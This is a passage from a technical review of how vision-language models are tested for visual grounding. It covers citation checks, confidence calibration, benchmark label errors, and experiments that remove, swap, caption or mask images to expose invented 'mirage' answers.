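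This is compatible with CiteVQA's own breakdown, which attributes only 1% to 5% of failures to imprecise boxes, because that category covers only boxes that at least partly overlap a crucial passage. A model that knows which sentence it needs but writes unusable coordinates would usually miss the passage altogether, so its failure would be classed as citing the wrong passage. Image resolution also matters. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page for Qwen3-VL-235B, its average answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, and the share of questions it passed fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. Most open models received reduced pages, while several closed ones received full-resolution pages or the PDF itself, so part of the gap between open and closed models may come from the input.

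A correct citation does not prove that the model used the passage either. In CiteVQA's format, the citation comes after the claim it supports, so a model that learned a company's revenue in training could output the figure, then find a table containing it and cite that table correctly. The masking procedure does not rule this out, because it shows that the passage was necessary for the model that helped build the set, not for the model under test. The filter that removed questions answerable without a document does not rule it out either, since GPT-5.4 may have learned facts that Qwen3-VL-235B did not. To show that the tested model used the cited passage, a tester would have to hide or change the passage and see whether the model's answer changes.

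A quotation is somewhat better evidence than a box, because a model is very unlikely to produce the exact wording of a passage it has neither read nor memorized. But a quotation shows only that the passage reached the model. Developers can also train models to cite well. Liu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for correct answers with relevant quotations, and the share of its good answers that lacked adequate evidence fell to 28%. This training makes answers easier for a person to check, but the reward doesn't test whether the answers depend on the quoted text.

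### Recognition and overconfidence

In many applications the model has to name what it sees, and it may not know the name. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge with 3,500 questions about subjects such as birds, buildings, products and film characters. The questions don't require calculation or reading text in the image. The answer has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise.

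Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 47.4% right, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 46.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got about 37%, and GPT-5.2 got 28.0%. These averages leave out pictures of famous people, which some closed models refuse to identify. The scores are low partly because of how Zhou and colleagues chose the questions. They ran the candidates through five leading models, removed every question that all five got right, and then removed some of the other easy ones. All five models were wrong on 28% of the questions in the final set, so a model that took part in this screening would struggle to score much above 72%. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5, produced the set, and its annotators used GPT and Kimi to suggest additional subjects, which could favour things that these models know.

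A wrong name counts as a grounding failure, but the score does not show the cause. A model that calls a chestnut shortwing a robin may have misread the plumage, or seen it correctly but never learned the bird's name. Examining the image more carefully would help only in the first case.

The results on confidence are more useful for judging risk. Zhou and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They then sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

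ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is a group of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The result is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model with a stated confidence of 95% on every answer and an accuracy of 47% would have an error of 48 percentage points.

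Gemini 3 Pro came close to this. It reported at least 95% confidence on more than 85% of the questions, and its calibration error was 44 points. Of the five model versions tested, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 38 points, and one version of Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest, at 69. A user who trusted only the answers these models gave with near certainty would still accept most of their mistakes. The set overrepresents obscure subjects, though, so calibration error would probably be lower for everyday pictures.

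### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels make a fixed question set less reliable. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine every POPE question and agree on an answer. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the questions labelled "no", 1.7% had the wrong label, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background, and another 4.3% were ambiguous.

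After correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous questions, they ranked the 17 models again. Some moved a long way:

| Model | F1 with original labels (rank) | F1 with corrected labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

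Most of the errors were wrong "yes" labels, so the original set penalized correct "no" answers and favoured models that answered "yes" in doubtful cases. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to 44% of the original questions, gained ten places after the labels were corrected.

The labelling errors also hid real hallucinations. On the random variant, correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models, with InternVL2.5-26B rising from 60 to 111. These answers had been marked correct because the models made the same mistakes as the annotators. Models trained on COCO's images may have learned its annotators' habits, though visual similarity, such as that between a scooter and a motorcycle, could also explain the shared mistakes.

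A benchmark's labels can contain more errors than a strong model's answers. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on a faster way for VLMs to examine images, used Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels to check 234 answers that POPE's labels marked as wrong. Of these, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were actual errors. With the corrected labels, the AUROC of the system's reliability score (the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one) rose from about 80% to between 89% and 90%. A developer who evaluates a monitor on the original labels would underestimate how well it works, because many of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels.

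### Saturation, leakage and range

Lan and colleagues found that seven open models scored between 94% and 98% on POPE. The audit implies that 9.3% of "yes" questions and 1.7% of "no" questions in the full set have wrong labels. A model that answered every clear question correctly, and happened to match the label on every ambiguous one, would therefore score about 94.5%. If Lan and colleagues used the same mix of questions, some of the models they tested must have given answers that matched wrong labels. The mix may have been different, since the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested a year earlier averaged only 87% to 91%.

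POPE can no longer distinguish between good models. The difference between 97% and 98% is 30 questions out of 3,000, but about 165 labels are wrong. Even with corrected labels, there is little room to improve, because many models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly. Models can also score well without much visual detail. Those that Lan and colleagues tested did use the image, since their scores fell to about 50% without it, but they still scored 76% to 81% with three quarters of it blacked out.

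The usual response to saturation is to make harder question sets by testing questions on current models. Zhou and colleagues screened questions this way, and *WorldBench* (2026) contains 2,000 questions written so that leading models got them wrong. This gives new models room to improve, but, as with any hand-picked test, the score no longer estimates how often a model fails in practice. It also puts the models used for selection at a disadvantage against other models.

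Leakage, where test material ends up in a model's training data, is a particular problem for grounding tests because a model that has memorized an answer can give the same response as one that read the image. COCO's images and labels have been public for more than a decade. CiteVQA's documents come from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of them. They plan a private set of documents newer than the models' training data. For WorldVQA, Zhou and colleagues compared their images with large public collections and replaced near-duplicates with stills from videos. This makes a model less likely to recognize a particular picture, but it doesn't address private training data or new models that train on WorldVQA itself, which is now public.

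Keeping a set private prevents that, but then outsiders cannot check its labels. Public sets change over time. Liu and colleagues could verify only 719 of CiteVQA's 987 single-document questions because some of the linked PDFs had disappeared or no longer matched the annotations. WorldVQA has 3,500 questions in nine categories in the original paper, but the version in the *WorldVQA* documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, has 3,000 in eight. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) used only 1,874 questions, all in English. A WorldVQA score therefore means little unless the version and language are stated.

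Most sets are also narrow in range. POPE has 80 kinds of object, 500 photographs and one form of question, so even a perfect score would be almost no evidence of how well a model reads invoices or X-rays. *WorldBench* notes that the makers of earlier sets often sought varied tasks but rarely varied images, and it draws its own images from seven domains, including documents, charts and natural scenes. Even with more varied images, these sets don't test how a model responds when the image is missing or mismatched, because each supplies the image that belongs with the question.

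## Tests that remove the image

An image-removal test runs a labelled question set with and without its images and compares the results, because a score with the images does not show how well the model would have done without them. Testers use it to see what a model does when an upload fails, where the right response is to point out that the image is missing. They also use it to audit benchmarks. In an audit, the model has to answer every question, and its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing if the benchmark tests vision. Asadi and colleagues at Stanford used the test for both purposes in March 2026.

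### Phantom-0

Phantom-0 tests how a model behaves when the image is missing. It has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. The model receives each question with no image and no other instructions, except that "Answer based on the image" is added to questions that could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon. GPT-5 then judges whether each response mentions a missing image or expresses uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that do neither.

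All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Their answers were often very specific. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as 98. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

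Ordinary instructions raised mirage rates. Most models had rates of 90% to 100% when a system prompt told them to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", and the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the API, but mentioning an attachment brought the rates back to similar levels. Hospital software could easily add such a line to every request, so a developer should run this test with the exact prompts that the finished product sends.

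*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of how VLMs explain their answers when an input is missing, avoids false hints of this kind by never referring to a withheld input in the prompt. Phantom-0 questions always refer to an image, so they measure how a model responds to a false premise. They are the right test for a failed upload, because the software will still write the prompt as if the image were attached.

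The rates are fairly imprecise. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and each category has only ten questions. The judge's rule also misclassifies some responses. A refusal on safety grounds counts as a mirage if it doesn't mention the image or express any doubt, and an invented diagnosis doesn't count if the model adds that it is unsure.

Later tests show that high mirage rates are common but not inevitable. Miah and colleagues reported mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 VLMs. Only three quarters of their inputs were invalid, so the models gave mirages on at least 76% of the invalid ones. But those inputs were blank or unrelated images, so the study does not directly replicate Phantom-0. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did remove the image. They asked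 open models 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. Without the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question, while Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B went on answering.

### Invented diagnoses

To see what findings a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of medical image without attaching any images: chest X-rays, brain MRIs, heart traces (ECGs), pathology slides and photographs of moles. They asked each question 200 times. For all five kinds, diseases together outnumbered "normal" and responses without a diagnosis, although these were among the most common individual results. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

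The wording of the prompt probably contributed to this. It stated that one image was attached, called it "this imaging of my" chest X-ray or brain MRI, and asked for a "final diagnosis". People who ask for a diagnosis are more likely to be ill than people who have routine scans, and the model may have learned this correlation. The result also comes from a single model. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 was asked whether a nonexistent chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, and it reported clear lungs and no acute abnormality. False reassurance could do as much harm as a false alarm, because it might send a sick patient home.

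### The mirage score

For the audit of benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues ran four models with and without images on six question sets. Three were general: MMMU-Pro and two video sets, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The other three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams). They left the prompts unchanged when they removed the images, so a model could still read "You are given a radiology image". They then calculated a mirage score:

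mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models averaged 70% to 80% across the benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

A high mirage score is partly a product of guessing. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 0.63. But the version of MMMU-Pro in this test has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. If we subtract that from both accuracies, the ratio is

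(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 0.45

The subtraction assumes that a model either determines the correct answer or picks an option at random. Under that assumption, GPT-5.1 determined 31% of the answers without images and 68% with them.

Asadi and colleagues published the counts for three models on three of the benchmarks, so we can repeat the calculation. We calculated the last two columns below ourselves. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options, so guessing scores 20%.

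| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
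| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

All nine corrected ratios are well above zero, so the text of these questions reveals a lot about the answers. But the ratios are much lower than the headline figures of 70% to 80%. One of the paper's main claims is that accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, for every pairing of model and benchmark. That would mean every mirage score was above 0.5, but Gemini 3 Pro's score is below 0.5 on two benchmarks, which contradicts the claim. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may come from different runs.

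If these figures come from the same runs, neither MicroVQA nor MedXpertQA-MM could average much above 73%, even if the fourth model, Claude Opus 4.5, did as well without images as with them. The 99% at the top of the medical range would then have to come from VQA-RAD. All 430 of its questions in this test have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

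### Why an instruction to guess lowers the score

Before this study, benchmark designers often looked for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that it had none and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with what they call "mirage mode", where they left out the image without telling the model. For guess mode, they added instructions telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should "take your best guess based on your knowledge" and write down its reason. The model was less accurate in guess mode, and the difference appeared in most subjects on MMMU-Pro. Mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guess mode did better in five, and two were tied. If the instructions made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times.

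One of their side experiments fits their idea that a model in mirage mode draws on hidden patterns in the questions. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about how those benchmarks are written. For example, if the correct option in a benchmark tends to be the most detailed one, a model could learn to choose that option without being able to describe the pattern.

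But the added sentence reveals that the image is missing, asks for a guess, points the model towards its general knowledge and requests a reason, and any of these could lower the score. For instance, a model that has to justify its choice from medical knowledge might reject the detailed option because it can't defend it. Running mirage mode with only the request for a reason added would help to separate these effects. The comparison also covers only one model.

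Whatever the cause, a guess-mode check finds too few of the questions that a model can answer without images. This affects benchmarks that used the check as a filter. MicroVQA used guessing without images to remove language shortcuts, but GPT-5.1 still scored 44% on it in mirage mode, against 20% for random guessing. The problem does not affect older blind baselines, such as the one Goyal and colleagues used for the VQA dataset, because researchers train those models without images from the start, so they can use any pattern in the text.

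MMStar, from 2024, aims to include only questions that require the image, and MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still scored 48% on MMMU-Pro without images, so such a filter guarantees little for later models. A newer model may have more knowledge, may have been trained on the questions, or may detect patterns that the filtering models did not.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

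Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to exploit these patterns. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions from the public part of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark with about 696,000 questions, after removing the X-ray images. On the benchmark's held-out test, it outperformed all the multimodal models in their comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test questions.

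The human scores come from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested three radiology residents on 200 randomly chosen cases. The residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%, an average of 70.9%. They had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison does not show that a text-only model knows more radiology than they do. The best model in the paper's own tests, Google's medical VLM MedGemma, scored 83.2%.

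How the benchmark was made probably explains much of the result. GPT-4o wrote the questions and all four options from radiology reports, without the images. A model trained on 100,000 examples can learn which kinds of wrong answer GPT-4o tends to make up. More than a third of the questions also test whether the model can identify absent findings. Radiologists routinely note the absence of a few common problems, so these answers may be easy to predict. Experts who compared 200 of the questions with the X-rays found only one mismatch.

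This experiment shows that it is possible to do well on ReXVQA without looking at the films, but not that MedGemma did so.

Lotfinia and colleagues used a text-only medical model as a control and showed how much its score depends on the choice of films. On 452 questions about findings that were all present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B scored with the films. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On another part of the test, which had equal numbers of films with and without each of 13 findings, the control's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) was 49.5%, about what random guessing would score.

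### Removing the questions a model can answer blind

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for repairing an existing benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions each one gets right.
2. Delete every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, and delete whatever it gets right as well.
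4. Run all the models with images on the questions that are left.

They applied it to three models and three benchmarks, without the optional step. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
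| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Models probably answered many of the deleted questions correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions whose text contained no clues to the answers, at least one model would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. With five options, the figure is 49%. So B-Clean would wrongly delete about half of the questions, or 94% with ten models and four options. Deleting only the questions that a model consistently gets right over several runs would reduce this problem.

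The deletions also change what a score means. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same text would score zero, because B-Clean deletes every question it can get right. A model that picks options at random would still score 20% or 25%, so chance is no longer the lowest score to expect. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing, although a random guesser would score that low about 5% of the time on 240 questions.

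The remaining questions are also unusually difficult. Every model answered them incorrectly from the text alone, so the wording tends to lead models away from the correct option. Some also require knowledge that the models lack. A model could identify every detail in a microscope slide and still be unable to name the protein that would produce that pattern, in which case its low score would reflect missing knowledge more than poor vision.

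The images also helped Gemini 3 Pro on the questions that B-Clean deleted as compromised. Based on the published figures, the model got about 82% of these 802 MicroVQA questions right with images and 42% without them. That is a gain of about 40 percentage points, compared with 23 points on the questions B-Clean kept. B-Clean therefore removed most of the benchmark's evidence that Gemini 3 Pro uses the images.

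Asadi and colleagues describe B-Clean as a relative comparison among the participating models and warn against treating its scores as absolute measures. This is sensible, because a model not used in the cleaning could still answer some of the remaining questions correctly from the text alone. Even the relative comparison is uncertain. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks after cleaning, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text-based answers had inflated the original rankings. But the two models were then only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. These results are stronger evidence that GPT-5.1 lost its original 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro than that Gemini 2.5 Pro is now ahead.

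### Building a benchmark with a known blind score

Designers can avoid deleting questions by choosing images so that the question text alone doesn't reveal the answer. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs each two-choice question with two images that have opposite answers, much like Goyal and colleagues' rebalanced pairs. Without images, four models, including Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini, scored exactly 50%. The pairing guarantees this score for any model that gives the same answer each time it gets the same question. Because the blind score is known in advance, the score with images is easier to interpret.

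In the same test, invalid answers in the blind run inflated GPT-4o's apparent gain from the images. The gain appeared to be 65.6 percentage points, far more than for any of those four models, but without images almost all its responses were outside the required A-or-B format and counted as wrong. If it had given a valid answer each time, it would have scored 50%, and the gain would have been only about 16 points. A tester who reports the difference between two runs should therefore also report how often the model declined or gave an unusable answer in each.

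Open-ended questions also leave less room for guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive visual reasoning with 522 tasks. As a check, it also ran GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, three times on each task without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. A model that answered 77 yes-or-no questions by coin toss, three times each, would also pass about 67 at least once, but it would pass about ten every time. So there is little sign that GPT-6 Astra could reliably answer any group of these questions from the text. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that a strong language model does not necessarily do well without images if the questions are well designed.

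GPT-6 Astra still invented visual evidence in this test. One question was what had recently created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. Without the image, the model proposed a flash flood or mudflow and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. The words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" already made a flood likely, and the invented details happened to match the picture.

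### What removal cannot show

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. A doctor who knows a patient's history can often guess what an X-ray will show but may still consult it. Asadi and colleagues make the same point about their own results and say they do not claim that models never use images.

A removal test does not show how a model arrives at its answers when it has the images, so it does not support the stronger conclusions that some readers drew. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* took mirage scores of 70% to 80% to mean that the images contributed only the other 20% to 30% of performance. Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, argued in his commentary *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that many jobs that require visual understanding are probably safe until entirely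 new techniques appear.

Comparing individual answers gives more information than comparing two averages. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, sorts each of its 2,579 questions with images into one of four groups: right both with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, or wrong both times. The same mirage score can result from very different group sizes. GPT-5.1 scored 48% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76% with them. It could have got between 24% and 48% of the questions right both times, so the share it got right only with the image could be anywhere from 28% to 52%.

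A model may use the image even on questions that it can also answer correctly without it. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64.3% of its correct answers when the X-ray was removed. If it had ignored the X-ray in all those cases, swapping in another patient's X-ray could have changed at most the other 35.7%. But when the replacement X-ray had the opposite correct answer, 48.4% of the originally correct answers changed. At least 12.7% therefore depended on the X-ray when the model had one, even though the model could give the same answers without it.

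A large drop after removal can also be misleading. A model might say "yes" whenever it receives any X-ray and "no" when it receives none. Removing the image would change every answer, even though the model never used what the X-ray showed. A hospital would want a model to decline when an upload fails, but declining does not prove good grounding. Gemma-4-26B refused every question about findings when Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray. When they instead gave it an X-ray with the opposite correct answer, it repeated 46% of the answers it had originally got right.

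## Tests that replace, mask or edit the image

Removing an X-ray shows how a model responds when the image is missing. A hospital also needs to know how the model responds to the wrong X-ray, and to the right one when it shows something unusual. Testers can check this by keeping the question the same and replacing the whole image, masking part of it, or making a small edit that changes the correct answer. Finer changes can show more precisely what an answer depends on, but they often make it less clear what the model should have answered.

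### Blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues ran their four-image test on 1,000 held-out questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames. They grouped all questions that shared an image or had identical wording, then kept each group together when splitting the data so that no test question or its image could appear in training.

Before training, the ten original models produced mirages (in the broad sense that includes blank and wrong images) on 45.0% to 88.2% of the 3,000 invalid inputs. After training with TIDE, a two-stage method, the rates were 2.9% to 18.1% across 15 trained versions. On the 288 questions not inspected during development, the rates fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%, so familiarity with the test doesn't explain the improvement.

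The results differ greatly between inputs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, they were:

| Image supplied | Kind of failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Proper | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

After training, the model still answered about a quarter of the questions that came with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's film. A developer who tested only black images would miss this and conclude that training had solved the problem.

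Smaller experiments on 500 development questions show that the learned behaviour can be narrow. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model on only proper and black images, it stopped producing mirages on black images but produced them on 92% of wrong images. Before this training, it had produced them on 37% of wrong images from the same domain and 25% of those from other domains. Training on unanswerable questions about proper images raised the overall mirage rate to 77%, from 45% for the untrained model. Training the model to decline wrong images did work, and images picked at random worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

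Training on proper images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. This matters to anyone who adapts a released model to their own data, because ordinary fine-tuning uses only proper images. The rate may have risen because the model learned to give short answers. Instructing the model to answer directly, without this training, also raised the rate, to 90%, perhaps because a bare answer leaves no room to mention a problem with the image.

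The main drawback of TIDE is false abstention. Its rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in random seed, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined valid images most often. Two runs of InternVL3-8B differed even more. One had a mirage rate of 13.5% and a false abstention rate of 6.2%, while the other had rates of 2.9% and 44.3%, and its accuracy on proper images fell from 53% before training to 36%.

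Much of this variation comes from how readily each version declines, which a developer can adjust after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which cut one version's false abstention rate from 29% to 10% but raised its mirage rate from 6% to 10%. Prompts gave a worse trade-off on the same questions. Instructing the model to abstain gave a mirage rate of 7% and a false abstention rate of 38%. Asking it to check first whether the image supported the question gave a mirage rate of 0.8% and a false abstention rate of 71%.

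Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unsuitable images did not noticeably improve its reading of suitable ones. It scored 56.2% on HallusionBench's original and edited images before training and 56.7% after.

Blank images are also unusual inputs, and models respond differently to different kinds of missing evidence. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time when the photograph was three-quarters noise, 5% of the time when black covered three quarters of it, and never when there was no image. A failed upload might produce a grey placeholder, an error icon or nothing at all, so a developer should test with whatever the product sends the model in that case.

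Wrong images from the same domain are more realistic, but responses to them are harder to score. Ahmed and colleagues' annotators disagreed on about a third of these responses, so some of the 24.4% may reflect disagreement about what counts as a failure.

### Image swaps in medical models

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used image swaps to study how training affects medical VLMs. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one further trained on medical questions without images, and one trained on questions with images. Both kinds of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each version answered questions from four medical benchmarks with the correct image, with another question's image, and with a blank image.

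Training with images gave the highest accuracy, 58.8%, according to *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs' summary of the study. But image sensitivity, the share of answers that change when the image is swapped, fell from 48.2% in the original model to 39.8%. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that the other 60.2% of answers "ignore image content entirely".

A model can use the image and still give the same answer after the image is replaced, because that answer can be correct for both images. Answers can also change by chance, and a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will change about half of them. Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore lower its image sensitivity (the share of answers that change) without making it use images any less.

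It helps to distinguish answers that merely change when the image is swapped from answers that the correct image makes right. *Beyond Accuracy* reports how often the correct image helped and the ratio of help to harm. We calculated the second and third rows below from those figures, taking "help" to mean that an answer was right only with the correct image and "harm" that it was right only with the swapped one.

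| Effect of swapping the image | Original model | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with the proper image | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Right only with the swapped image | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| All changed answers | 48.2% | 39.8% |

About half of the 8.4-point fall in sensitivity came from fewer switches between wrong answers, which is not a loss of useful grounding. The net benefit of the correct image (the first row minus the second) fell from 12.8 to 9.9 points, a smaller drop than the fall in sensitivity suggests.

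On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the version trained without images did better with the wrong slides (65%) than with the right ones (56%). A randomly chosen slide carries little information about the answer, so most of the 65% must have come from the text or from guessing. On the radiology set VQA-RAD, both trained versions were 63% accurate. With blank images, the one trained without images kept 81% of that accuracy, or about 51%, which is no better than guessing if the questions have yes-or-no answers. Cohere Labs takes this as evidence that the model was largely guessing from the question, although a test with blank images cannot show how the model used the real ones.

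In one example, the question asked whether the liver was normal, but the image was a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The version trained without images wrote in its reasoning that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for assessing the liver, then described a normal liver. Ahmed and colleagues' judge counts any claim about the absent subject as a mirage, so it would fail this answer, while a judge that only checks whether a response mentions a problem would pass it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of test with training on "hard negatives", wrong examples that are hard to tell from right ones. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty of the wrong images may matter less than including them at all.

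### Replacing the image with a caption

A caption gives the model information from the image without the image itself. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, used this to test eight open models on nine benchmarks. Each model answered every question with the original image, with a caption written by InternVL3-14B, with no image, with a white image and with random noise. Two of their measures are:

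visual dependence = (accuracy with image − accuracy without image) / accuracy with image

caption substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

Visual dependence is one minus the mirage score that Asadi and colleagues used, so guessing affects it in the same way. A caption substitution score near zero means the model does about as well with the caption as with the picture, and a negative score means it does better with the caption.

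In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Removing images lowered accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others. On CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph shows, average accuracy dropped from 78.6% to 9.5% without images. On MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects, it dropped from 46.5% to 42.7%.

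Comparing all three conditions can help to locate a fault. From the published ratios, we can work out the scores of two models on MMMU:

| Model | No image | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B | 48% | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46% | 55% | 58% |

The two models had similar scores without the image and similar scores with the caption, but only Qwen3-VL did better with the image than without it. InternVL3.5 could use the relevant information as text, so its weakness was probably in getting that information from the image. Fu and colleagues suggest that its vision encoder is poorly connected to its language model. A test that only compared scores with and without the image would show that InternVL3.5 did slightly worse with it, but not that the model could answer more of the questions from a caption.

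A good score when captions replace images doesn't show that a model ignores images. Any competent language model could answer questions about an X-ray from a radiologist's report, because the radiologist has already interpreted the image. The caption's accuracy also limits the score. In one picture of simple shapes, a small yellow cube was partly hidden behind another cube, and the caption said that it "appears cylindrical or rounded". The answer was "cube" with the picture but "cylinder" with the caption, because the second answer followed the caption's error.

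### Masking the part that matters

Masking tests whether an answer depends on the part of the image the question is about. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were present and used one program to locate each object and another to trace its outline. They blacked out either the object or the whole rectangle around it. In a third version, they used Gemini 3 to replace the object with something unrelated.

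Covering the object often had little effect. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 96% of the original questions, 90% with the object blacked out and 74% with the rectangle blacked out. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 93%, 75% and 44%.

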